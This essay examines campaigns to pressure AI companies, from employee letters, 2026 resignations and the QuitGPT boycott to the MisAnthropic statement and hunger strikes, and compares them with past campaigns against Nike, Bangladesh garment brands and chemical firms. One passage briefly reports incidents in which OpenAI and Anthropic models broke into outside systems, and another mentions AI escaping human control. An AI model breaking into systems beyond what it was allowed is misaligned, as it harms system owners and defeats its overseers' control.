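Google's pledge was voluntary, with no expiry date and no penalty for breaking it, and it depended on employees who would protest if the company broke it. By 2025 Google had been through large layoffs, and OpenAI and Meta had loosened their own limits on military use. Keeping the pledge also meant giving up more business than before. Maven was a small contract for Google in 2018, though executives hoped it would lead to larger ones. By 2025 armed forces wanted AI for many purposes, and rivals were ready to sell it to them.

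Staff tried again in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the use of its models, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their own leaders to refuse the same uses. This was a clever way to deal with competition, because the Pentagon could not have replaced Anthropic with a more compliant supplier if the others had also refused. But OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, and the companies did not act together as the signatories had wanted. OpenAI said the agreement respected both limits, and the letter may have encouraged it to ask for them.

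Their demand was also much smaller than the one in 2018, when Google's employees asked the company to stay out of warfare altogether. In 2026, staff largely took military work for granted and asked for two exceptions.

### The resignations of 2026

Researchers had been leaving AI companies with public warnings for years, usually to little effect. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* called the letter cryptic and noted that Sharma did not specify a reason for leaving.

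Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September after three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post on X, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but had locked themselves into a race because they believed no rival would be as careful.

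The post had more than 115 million views, according to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), a blog essay about engineers' responsibility. Coxon was neither senior nor famous, so the reaction needs some explanation. Leaving two months before any of Coxon's shares vested was costly, which made the warning hard to dismiss as marketing, a common suspicion when AI companies describe their products as dangerous. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

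Colleagues who had not resigned then publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. In Hirschman's terms, exit and voice worked together. Coxon's departure drew attention, and people who still had access to the company's work confirmed what Coxon had said about it. If Hubinger and Marks had left a year earlier, a spokesperson could more easily have described Coxon as a junior engineer with unusual opinions.

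David Robinson left OpenAI at the start of October. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Campaigners had spent much of 2025 trying to get companies to publish such reports on time. In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson blamed a broken culture rather than a missing rule, and argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes these passages. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson wanted laboratories to run more like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety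 and security practices.

Robinson's criticism suggests that outside campaigns can demand a document much more easily than a culture. They can check whether a document exists, but almost nobody except insiders can tell whether a company has the culture. Insiders still take risks when they speak up. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI had recently parted with three safety researchers over an alleged leak of sensitive information, though nobody has reported a link to Robinson's departure.

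The resignations clearly changed the public conversation. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention to AI risk in the days after Coxon's post, which grew when the chief executives themselves called for a slowdown. Evidence that a resignation changed a company's decision is harder to find. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training to investigate incidents in which their models broke into outside systems. OpenAI's longer pause later in September followed Florida's request to a court.

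### Whether to leave or stay

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. Bengio (2026) grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that each company must build advanced AI first because its rivals would be worse, since on his reading of the evidence none of them is ready to build it safely.

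Bengio has an interest here, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI that is safe by design, and he says in the letter that it needs people. But those openings also answer the objection that safety researchers who leave would have nowhere useful to go. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, which independently assesses risks from AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) expects little political will for restraint while only the companies can see what their best systems do. He hopes to show at METR that independent checks are possible. Researchers who leave for organizations like these continue to use their expertise. Those who move to a rival developer do too, but their move does nothing to slow the industry. Two of the Right to Warn signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler,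 now work at Anthropic.

Much of the case for staying at an AI company depends on who would replace a researcher who leaves. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that plenty of excellent engineers want these jobs, so a company will replace a worried researcher with an equally able one who doesn't care about extinction. The research would continue at the same speed, with less attention to the most important problems. Halberstadt adds that people have far more influence inside a company than outside it.

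These two claims are hard to reconcile, because managers have little reason to listen to a safety researcher's objections if they can easily replace that researcher. Halberstadt's argument works best for junior staff who do their assigned work conscientiously, and less well for anyone who stays to change the company's decisions. It also applies more to some jobs than others. Coxon's work made models more capable, so even a short delay in replacing Coxon would slow the race slightly, whereas a gap on a safety team might just leave a problem unnoticed.

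Some people plan to stay at AI companies so that they can raise the alarm at the critical moment. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to doubt that this will work. Companies know about the risk of leaks, so they will probably limit the most important information to senior staff and guard it more strictly as the stakes rise. An insider can raise the alarm only once, and the public will respond only if the danger is clear. Hirschman described a related problem among officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who privately opposed the Vietnam War. They could tell themselves that the policy would be even worse without them, and this reason seemed stronger as the policy got worse.

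In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) makes a more ambitious case for staying. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies and employees who take the danger seriously should stop regardless of what their rivals do. Alexander favours a global pause but doubts it will happen. Without one, he wants the most careful companies to be ahead, with the best possible safety teams, so that they can use the last months of their lead to make very advanced systems safe. He argues that safety-minded people who quit now would weaken this backup plan, and might raise the chance of a global pause only slightly or not at all.

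Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan amounts in practice to the one that openly nationalistic technologists favour. On both plans, he wrote, "we are the good guys", and so should build dangerous AI before the bad guys do. The resemblance should worry Alexander, because every company can believe this about itself, and Coxon said that Anthropic's staff already did. But it does not refute him, because if a pause is out of reach, it still matters who is ahead.

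A second reply concerns the effect of quitting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that much of humanity's chance may lie in the backup plan, but thinks that people who leave while raising the alarm obviously help to raise awareness, and that moderate versions of the strategy might help even the backup plan. The first claim is hard to deny after September 2026, because Coxon's post did more for public awareness than years of research by one engineer could plausibly have done for safety. A tenth such resignation might not do the same, since news organisations lose interest in repeated events and each departure leaves fewer people inside who can confirm the next one.

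Bengio's advice is therefore more convincing for people who make models more capable than for those who test them or study how to control them. Halberstadt suggests that safety staff who stay coordinate with colleagues and announce publicly, in advance, what would make them resign. That would make the threat visible before anyone has to carry it out. A company can ignore one engineer's red line, but if forty members of a safety team named the same one, managers would know which decision would make the team leave.

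## Boycotts, protests and public statements against AI companies

Most campaigners have never worked at an AI company, so they can't threaten to resign from one. They can still damage a company's reputation by driving away customers, worrying investors, or showing that its conduct contradicts what it says about itself.

A boycott hurts a company when many customers care about the complaint, can easily find a substitute, and together spend enough that the company would rather concede than lose their business. Chatbots are easy to replace because a user can open an account with a rival in a few minutes.

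Investors are harder to use against a company, because anyone who sells a share sells it to another investor. To lower the share price, campaigners have to make investors expect lower profits. Even then, the company itself loses money only if it is about to raise more capital, although managers and staff who own shares become poorer whenever the price falls.

Pointing out a contradiction between a company's claims and its conduct works only if the company has made a claim about itself, people rely on that claim when they buy from the company, work for it or regulate it, and they can see that its conduct doesn't match. Such claims can also bring legal trouble. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it deceived consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. The consultant Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and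 AP)*, points out that the case is about what OpenAI said rather than whether its model is dangerous.

### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

QuitGPT began in early 2026 as a call to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers objected to a $25 million donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to a political group supporting President Trump. They also objected to US immigration authorities using a recruitment tool built on OpenAI's technology. The campaign grew suddenly at the end of February, when OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon just after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms.

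Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimated the effect, and TechCrunch published the figures. On Saturday 28 February, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app 295% more often than the day before, and downloads fell by 13%. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

The 295% rise in uninstalls is a change from one day to the next, so it is hard to interpret without the number of uninstalls on a normal day. If one user in 2,000 usually removes the app on a given day, about one in 500 did so that Saturday. Sensor Tower also estimates its figures without OpenAI's records. Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and a figure for one weekend can't show how many people came back.

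In early March the campaign's organisers said that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, but this count included people who had signed up on its website or shared its message. OpenAI had just announced 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers. If all 1.5 million had cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, OpenAI would have lost 3% of its subscribers and $360 million a year. The true loss was probably much smaller. King's research on boycotts suggests that the news coverage would have worried OpenAI more than the cancellations.

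### Investors with questions

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that compares large companies on social issues, coordinates investors who press technology companies about the ethics of AI. By November 2025 its coalition had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion, according to the alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). That sum is everything these investors manage, not just their holdings in the companies they contact. They work in small groups, mostly through private conversations with the companies, and use the alliance's data on what 200 technology companies disclose.

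When the coalition started in September 2022, its only request was that 44 companies publish ethical principles for AI. Within a year and a half, 19 of them had published their first set. Some companies acknowledged that the coalition had caused or hastened their decision to publish new information, which is better evidence of influence than most campaigns against AI companies have. But ChatGPT came out two months after the coalition started, and many companies that then had to explain their use of AI would have written principles anyway. The World Benchmarking Alliance itself describes the increase as correlated with its efforts.

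Publishing principles also takes little effort. Since 2024 the investors have asked for board-level oversight, evidence of how companies apply their principles, and assessments of how AI affects human rights, among other things. The number of companies with a formal structure for governing AI, such as an ethics committee, rose from 19 in 2023 to 41 in 2024, but the alliance found few details of how these structures work in practice. The share of published principles that mention human rights fell from 60% to 53%, but the number of companies mentioning them rose because more principles had been published.

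Of the 76 companies that investors had contacted since 2022, 52 responded in some way. The largest American cloud companies, which usually means Amazon, Microsoft and Google, mostly avoided dialogue, so the investors had least success with the kind of company that builds or finances frontier AI. The cloud companies are so profitable that they hardly depend on any particular shareholder, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet have publicly traded shares.

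Even an investor who shares the campaigners' fears may have little leverage by the time he expresses them. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was one of Anthropic's first backers. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that he worried in social media posts that Anthropic, and AI generally, was advancing too quickly for society to control. Anthropic had needed his money in 2021, but in November 2026 it raised more than $80 billion from others.

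### The MisAnthropic statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short signed criticism of the company. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

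The main charge concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic's share prospectus supports much of this charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads self-improvement as the company's core business plan and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that the company won't slow down on its own.

Anthropic can answer that it is not contradicting itself. In a September essay quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that refusing to build the technology might leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Someone who believes this can consistently build the technology and warn about its dangers. The disagreement is then about speed, and the prospectus contains a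 good deal that critics can cite on that point.

The signatories' charge that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is also weaker than it looks. The organisers cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause unilaterally. Critics can fairly call that decision a retreat, but TIME reported it as an exclusive, with the company's reasons, according to the campaign website *Do not accept*.

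The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Judea Pearl. Leaders of PauseAI signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

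Such a range of people makes it hard to dismiss the statement as one faction's complaint, but some of them had other quarrels with Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin co-founded a rival, xAI. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. In July, Anthropic had been the only frontier developer to refuse to sign a letter against restricting such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The phrase "self-serving regulation" fits two opposing complaints about Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety complains that the company lobbied to weaken safety bills, whereas an advocate of open models may think it wants too many rules.

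The breadth of the coalition probably also explains why the statement makes no specific demand of Anthropic. The signatories ask readers to "reject" the company's attempt to gain power, but they don't ask the company to restore its pause commitment, for example. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, there is a harm but no way for the company to avoid it. But the more than 100 people who protested outside Anthropic's headquarters the next day wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation had started the September debate, was among them.

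The statement's timing drew attention, but it came too late to do much financial harm. Investors place most of their orders for new shares before the company sets the price, and Anthropic set its price on the day the statement appeared. It chose $83 a share, well above the $70 to $78 it had previously suggested (Ingram, 2026, *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*). The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. By 28 November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion, but share prices fall for many reasons, and investors had bought eagerly when the statement was news.

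Anthropic had also warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" and that the company's own safeguards might fail. The professors' statement agreed with this warning, so it was unlikely to dissuade investors who had read the prospectus and still wanted the shares. It was more likely to influence prospective employees, many of whom choose Anthropic because they believe it is careful.

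### Attacking the company with the best grade

Four months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had ranked Anthropic first of nine companies for safety. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement, and so did David Krueger, one of the experts who had graded the companies. Signing was consistent with the ranking, because the top grade was only a C+. As Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

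The signatories say they single out Anthropic because, although its rivals are racing too, only Anthropic uses a reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. If that reputation persuades worried researchers to build advanced AI they would otherwise have refused to build, it speeds up the race. Exposing a false reputation would then do more good than criticising a company that nobody trusts.

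In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, is unsure whether anyone is morally justified in building a technology that threatens everyone's life on the grounds that they will do it more safely than others. But he is confident that a company that does so must also do everything in its power to change the circumstances that supposedly force it to. On this view, behaving slightly better than OpenAI isn't enough, and Anthropic's leaders should be telling the public as plainly as they can how dangerous the race is. Soares accuses Amodei of changing the subject when a television interviewer asked whether AI could kill everyone.

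Other critics doubt that Anthropic ever deserved its reputation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the research group AI Now, said the company had marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" and focused too much on future catastrophes compared with present harms, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

One argument against choosing Anthropic as a target is that its customers and recruits may go to its competitors. Someone who gives up Claude for another leading chatbot will probably move to a company with a lower safety grade. If good reputations attract attacks, as King and McDonnell found, rivals may also decide not to seek a reputation for safety. That would be a loss if Anthropic's example has made other companies more careful. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) considers the company's overall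 strategy deeply flawed but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project also signed, although he had warned in 2023 against campaigns that punish companies for having safety policies. The two positions are compatible, since the statement attacks Anthropic for weakening its policies, not for publishing them. But someone who reads only the phrase "not a safe AI company" won't learn this, or that most of the other companies scored far worse.

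If campaigners attack the whole industry, no company can complain that it is suffering for being the best, but none is especially embarrassed either. The website *Do not accept*, for example, presents the companies' conduct as terms of service that the public never agreed to, and lists promises that several of them have broken. It also misreports the companies' best grade for preventing catastrophe as C-, when it was D+.

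A company that raises money and hires people by promising to be careful invites critics to compare its conduct with that promise. How much the criticism damages other companies' incentives depends on whether the critics say what would satisfy them. Rivals would have learned a more useful lesson from the MisAnthropic statement if its signatories had said which pledge they wanted restored.

### The hunger strikes of 2025

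In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist with the group Stop AI, began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. He wanted the company to end its race towards human-level AI. A few days after he began, Michaël Trazzi started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped after about a week for health reasons, and Sheremet stopped after 16 days.

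The London strikers asked for much less than Reichstadter did. They wanted Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, to say publicly that Google DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers did the same. Such a statement would have barely restricted the company at the time, because its rivals showed no sign of stopping.

Hunger strikers show how strongly they believe in their cause by suffering for it, much as Coxon did by giving up shares, and they try to make the people who work at the company feel responsible. They don't threaten its sales or investment. Prisoners who refuse food can put great pressure on a government because it holds them in custody and has to answer for their deaths. A company can say that strikers outside its offices are free to go home, and it can wait, since they must eventually stop or die.

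Neither company agreed to the demand. In January 2026, four months after the London strike, an interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so. This was close to what the strikers had wanted to hear, but he was giving his own view and did not commit Google to anything. The strikes did bring the idea of a conditional pause to reporters who might not have covered another open letter.

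### How companies answered their critics

A company's easiest response is to repeat the claim under attack. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and supported a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to pace its releases, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Ten days after the MisAnthropic statement, Nolan quoted a spokesperson as saying that Anthropic had tried to create a "race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. This answers the general accusation of hypocrisy, but not the specific charges about lobbying and weakened pledges.

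Amodei went further at the listing, addressing worries about what shareholders would demand. NPR reported that he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that Anthropic's systems were safe and would remain under human control, and not to bend to business or political pressure. He gave no test for that confidence, so Anthropic can always say it was confident enough. Still, campaigners can now quote the promise whenever the company releases a model in a hurry.

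Companies give more specific answers to specific criticism. When a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted was leaked, critics objected to its terms, and Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied in public. He said the draft had gone to a few congressional offices and did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Cimino addressed particular concerns at the margin but missed the central problem. Even so, the bill's critics had got the company to discuss its terms, whereas the MisAnthropic signatories had not got it to discuss its safety pledges.

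OpenAI responded much more aggressively in 2025. While defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News found. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena at home during dinner. OpenAI requested his private messages about SB 53, the Californian safety bill that Encode was supporting, including messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Calvin accused the company of using Musk's lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

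OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether the groups opposing OpenAI's restructuring were connected with Musk, and that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. Encode and The Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them.

Kwon's explanation is partly reasonable. A company facing a very rich opponent may want to know whether he is paying its other critics, and Encode had chosen to take part in the case. But a request limited to funding would have answered that question, and Kwon's explanation doesn't show why OpenAI also needed messages about a state bill, or every former employee Johnston had spoken to. The subpoenas also hurt OpenAI's standing with its own staff. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great"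 and said he might be risking his career by saying so.

### Changes that followed

OpenAI made the clearest concession during the ChatGPT boycott. On 2 March 2026, two days after the surge in uninstalls, Sam Altman admitted that the company had rushed its Pentagon agreement and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI then added wording that barred the intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

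OpenAI's changes to the deal can't be attributed to the boycott alone, because the company's employees and the press were objecting to the same deal that weekend. OpenAI kept the contract and changed some of its terms, which satisfied part of the criticism. Managers who expect p × D to be modest would choose that kind of concession.

Anthropic made a more substantial change in October, when it gave six people from METR, an independent evaluator, access to company hardware, offices and internal tools. METR can publish its own assessment of Anthropic's risks, and the company cannot veto it, according to Neely. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

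Campaigners had long asked for this kind of outside scrutiny. But the announcement came after Anthropic signed a White House accord in which developers promised to work with independent evaluators, so the government may deserve more credit than the campaigners. The MisAnthropic statement appeared a month after the announcement and did not mention the arrangement. If METR publishes something that embarrasses Anthropic, critics will have better evidence about the company's conduct than its prospectus could provide.

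## What anti-sweatshop and other corporate campaigns achieved

Campaigners targeted clothing brands, chemical manufacturers and food companies long before they targeted AI developers, so researchers have had time to measure what happened afterwards to wages, pollution and hen welfare. Some campaigns brought large pay rises or safer buildings, while others produced little more than a code of conduct.

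### Nike's suppliers in Indonesia

In the 1990s contractors in Asia made all of Nike's athletic shoes, more than a third of them in Indonesia. In 1992 the American activist Jeff Ballinger published an Indonesian worker's pay slip in Harper's Magazine, showing that she earned about 14 cents an hour. Nike at first responded that it didn't own the factories. Students, unions and journalists kept up the criticism, and in 1998 the chief executive, Phil Knight, admitted that Nike's products had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime and arbitrary abuse". He promised to raise the minimum age for workers, meet American air-quality standards in the shoe factories and let outside groups take part in inspections.

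In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, Harrison and Scorse (2010) tested whether the campaigns raised pay by comparing wage growth in Indonesian firms before and after the campaigns began. They looked at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the regions or industries that activists targeted, and used other firms as a baseline to exclude anything that raised wages everywhere. For example, if pay rose by 50% in the targeted firms and 35% elsewhere (invented figures), they would attribute the difference of 15 percentage points to the campaigns.

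Harrison and Scorse found large real wage gains in the targeted firms. The firms also invested less and made lower profits, and smaller plants became more likely to close, but there was no significant effect on employment. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004), an earlier version of the work, reported a 50% rise in real wages for unskilled workers at targeted plants, but that figure combines the effect of the campaigns with that of a steep increase in Indonesia's minimum wage. Harrison and Scorse estimated that the campaigns themselves added an extra 10% to 20%.

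*Improving the conditions of workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005) estimates that the minimum wage reduced unskilled employment across manufacturing by as much as 10 percentage points. The campaigns did not significantly reduce it in textiles, footwear and clothing, where demand was growing fast enough for exporting firms to hire more people despite higher wages. Some targeted plants closed, but the surviving ones made up for the lost jobs. Similar campaigns might reduce employment in a shrinking industry.

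Harrison and Scorse identified targeted firms by location and product, so another change in the same districts could account for some of the gains. The Dutch-based Clean Clothes Campaign, which might be expected to credit activists abroad, attributes the improvements of the 1990s largely to legal changes and labour organising inside Indonesia, with foreign campaigns in a supporting role. Harrison and Scorse's data, from Indonesian districts with factories supplying Nike, Reebok, Adidas and other brands, cover only 1990 to 1996, so Knight's later promises can't explain the wage gains.

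Higher pay did not end other abuses. In 2002 The Independent covered a report based on interviews with 35 workers at Nike and Adidas suppliers in Indonesia. The report found less sexual harassment and humiliation and better access to sick leave, but workers still feared losing their jobs if they joined active unions, and one had spent a month in prison for organising a strike at an Adidas supplier. A Nike executive fairly objected that 35 people could not represent a workforce of 110,000.

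About a decade after Nike set its standards, dozens of Indonesian workers making its Converse shoes told the Associated Press that supervisors mistreated them, including by slapping them and throwing shoes at them. Nike admitted that such abuse occurred among its contractors but said it could do little about it. One of the factories had started making Converse shoes four years after Nike bought the brand, so Nike could hardly blame an inherited contract for the abuse there.

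### What Nike's audits changed

Nike responded to its critics by inspecting its suppliers. In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, Locke, Qin and Brause (2006) studied how well this worked, using Nike's own audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005. Despite the company's considerable effort and spending, labor standards had stayed the same or got worse at nearly 80% of the suppliers they analyzed.

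This is stronger evidence than a few reporters' visits because it covers so much of Nike's supply chain. But it cannot show how the factories would have treated workers without audits, and some of the decline may be due to auditors getting better at finding violations.

Locke and colleagues think monitoring does little on its own because it leaves the causes of bad conditions in place. If a factory schedules its work badly, or spends days redoing faulty shoes, its managers will demand overtime to meet a delivery date, even if the code of conduct limits working hours. Conditions seemed to improve significantly where Nike, besides monitoring suppliers, helped them improve their scheduling, quality and efficiency.

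Later research supports part of this explanation. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) followed more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries as Nike encouraged them to adopt lean manufacturing, a way of organising production to reduce waste and delay. Noncompliance with labour standards, mainly those on wages and working hours, was 15 percentage points lower in factories that adopted it than in comparison factories. Health and safety did not improve, so better management seems to help with problems that poor management causes, but not with hazards such as blocked fire exits.

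Suppliers also gained little by behaving well. In *Does Compliance Pay?*, Distelhorst and Locke examined trade records for about 2,000 manufacturers and found that factories received about 4% more orders after they began to comply. The increase came from the clothing industry, activists' main target, which suggests that campaigns influence what buyers reward. But a factory owner may reasonably decide that 4% more business doesn't justify the cost of raising wages.

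### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories inside under an industry scheme, but their job was to check working conditions, not the building's structure.

Unions and labour groups had already proposed a safety agreement for Bangladesh that would take effect once four companies signed it. Before the collapse only two had done so, the American clothing company PVH and the German retailer Tchibo. Within weeks of the disaster, dozens of brands, including H&M and Zara's owner Inditex, signed a stronger version called the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined. The Accord covered about 1,600 factories and some two million workers, and worked like this:

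1. Engineers under an independent chief inspector examined each factory's structure, wiring and fire protection, and the Accord published their reports.
2. The owner had to carry out a repair plan with deadlines.
3. The brands had to make sure that the owner could afford the repairs, for example by offering a loan or paying more for clothes.
4. If an owner refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from that factory.
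5. A union that thought a brand had broken the agreement could complain to a committee with equal numbers of union and company members. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the result.

Joining the Accord was voluntary, but a brand that joined had a contract with the unions and could not drop its commitments by saying that circumstances had changed. In 2016 two international union federations took two brands to arbitration in The Hague, arguing that the brands had not made suppliers finish repairs on time or helped them pay for the work. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. The settlements kept the brands' names secret, so the unions could not publicly shame them.

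In the first 1,100 or so factories, engineers found more than 80,000 hazards. By 2018, when the original agreement expired, owners had dealt with about 85% of the hazards from the initial inspections. Many repairs ran well past their deadlines. Removing a lockable gate from a fire exit takes an afternoon, but installing alarms and sprinklers or strengthening a column takes far longer. Boilers were outside the remit of the Accord's engineers, so they had not inspected the one that exploded at a factory in the programme in July 2017, killing at least ten people.

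The 85% figure is more reliable than a company's own report, because engineers checked the repairs and both unions and brands oversaw them. It does not prove that the Accord prevented another collapse, and such disasters are too rare for a few years without one to prove it either. But engineers understand why overloaded buildings collapse, so a strengthened column is good evidence that a factory is safer, even if the weak column would never have failed.

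A rival scheme gives some idea of how much the arbitration mattered. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies declined to join the Accord and instead set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Like the Accord, the Alliance used outside engineers and cut off suppliers that would not make repairs, but unions were not parties to it and could not take its members to arbitration. When it closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. Inspection and the loss of orders may therefore have done more than arbitration to get repairs finished. The comparison is rough, because many factories supplied companies in both schemes, and Walmart and Gap might have offered much less without the Accord.

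### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984, a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, run by the American chemical company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

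Andrew King (not the King who studied boycotts) and Michael Lenox tested whether companies that adopted the Responsible Care code reduced pollution faster than others in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions each year. The sample covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of these companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned roughly a third of the plants.

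Comparing raw emissions would have been misleading, since a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in that year:

relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − expected weighted emissions

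A positive score means a plant is dirtier than others like it. King and Lenox averaged these scores across each company's plants and measured how they changed from year to year.

Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than comparable companies and did not improve any faster. In some models they improved significantly more slowly, but the gap was not significant in a model that allows for fixed differences between companies. That model depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Overall, the results give no sign that joining helped and some weak evidence that it did harm.

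The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and it improved faster after 1990 than before. Non-members accounted for the faster improvement, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. So a code can coincide with real improvement in an industry without causing any among its signatories.

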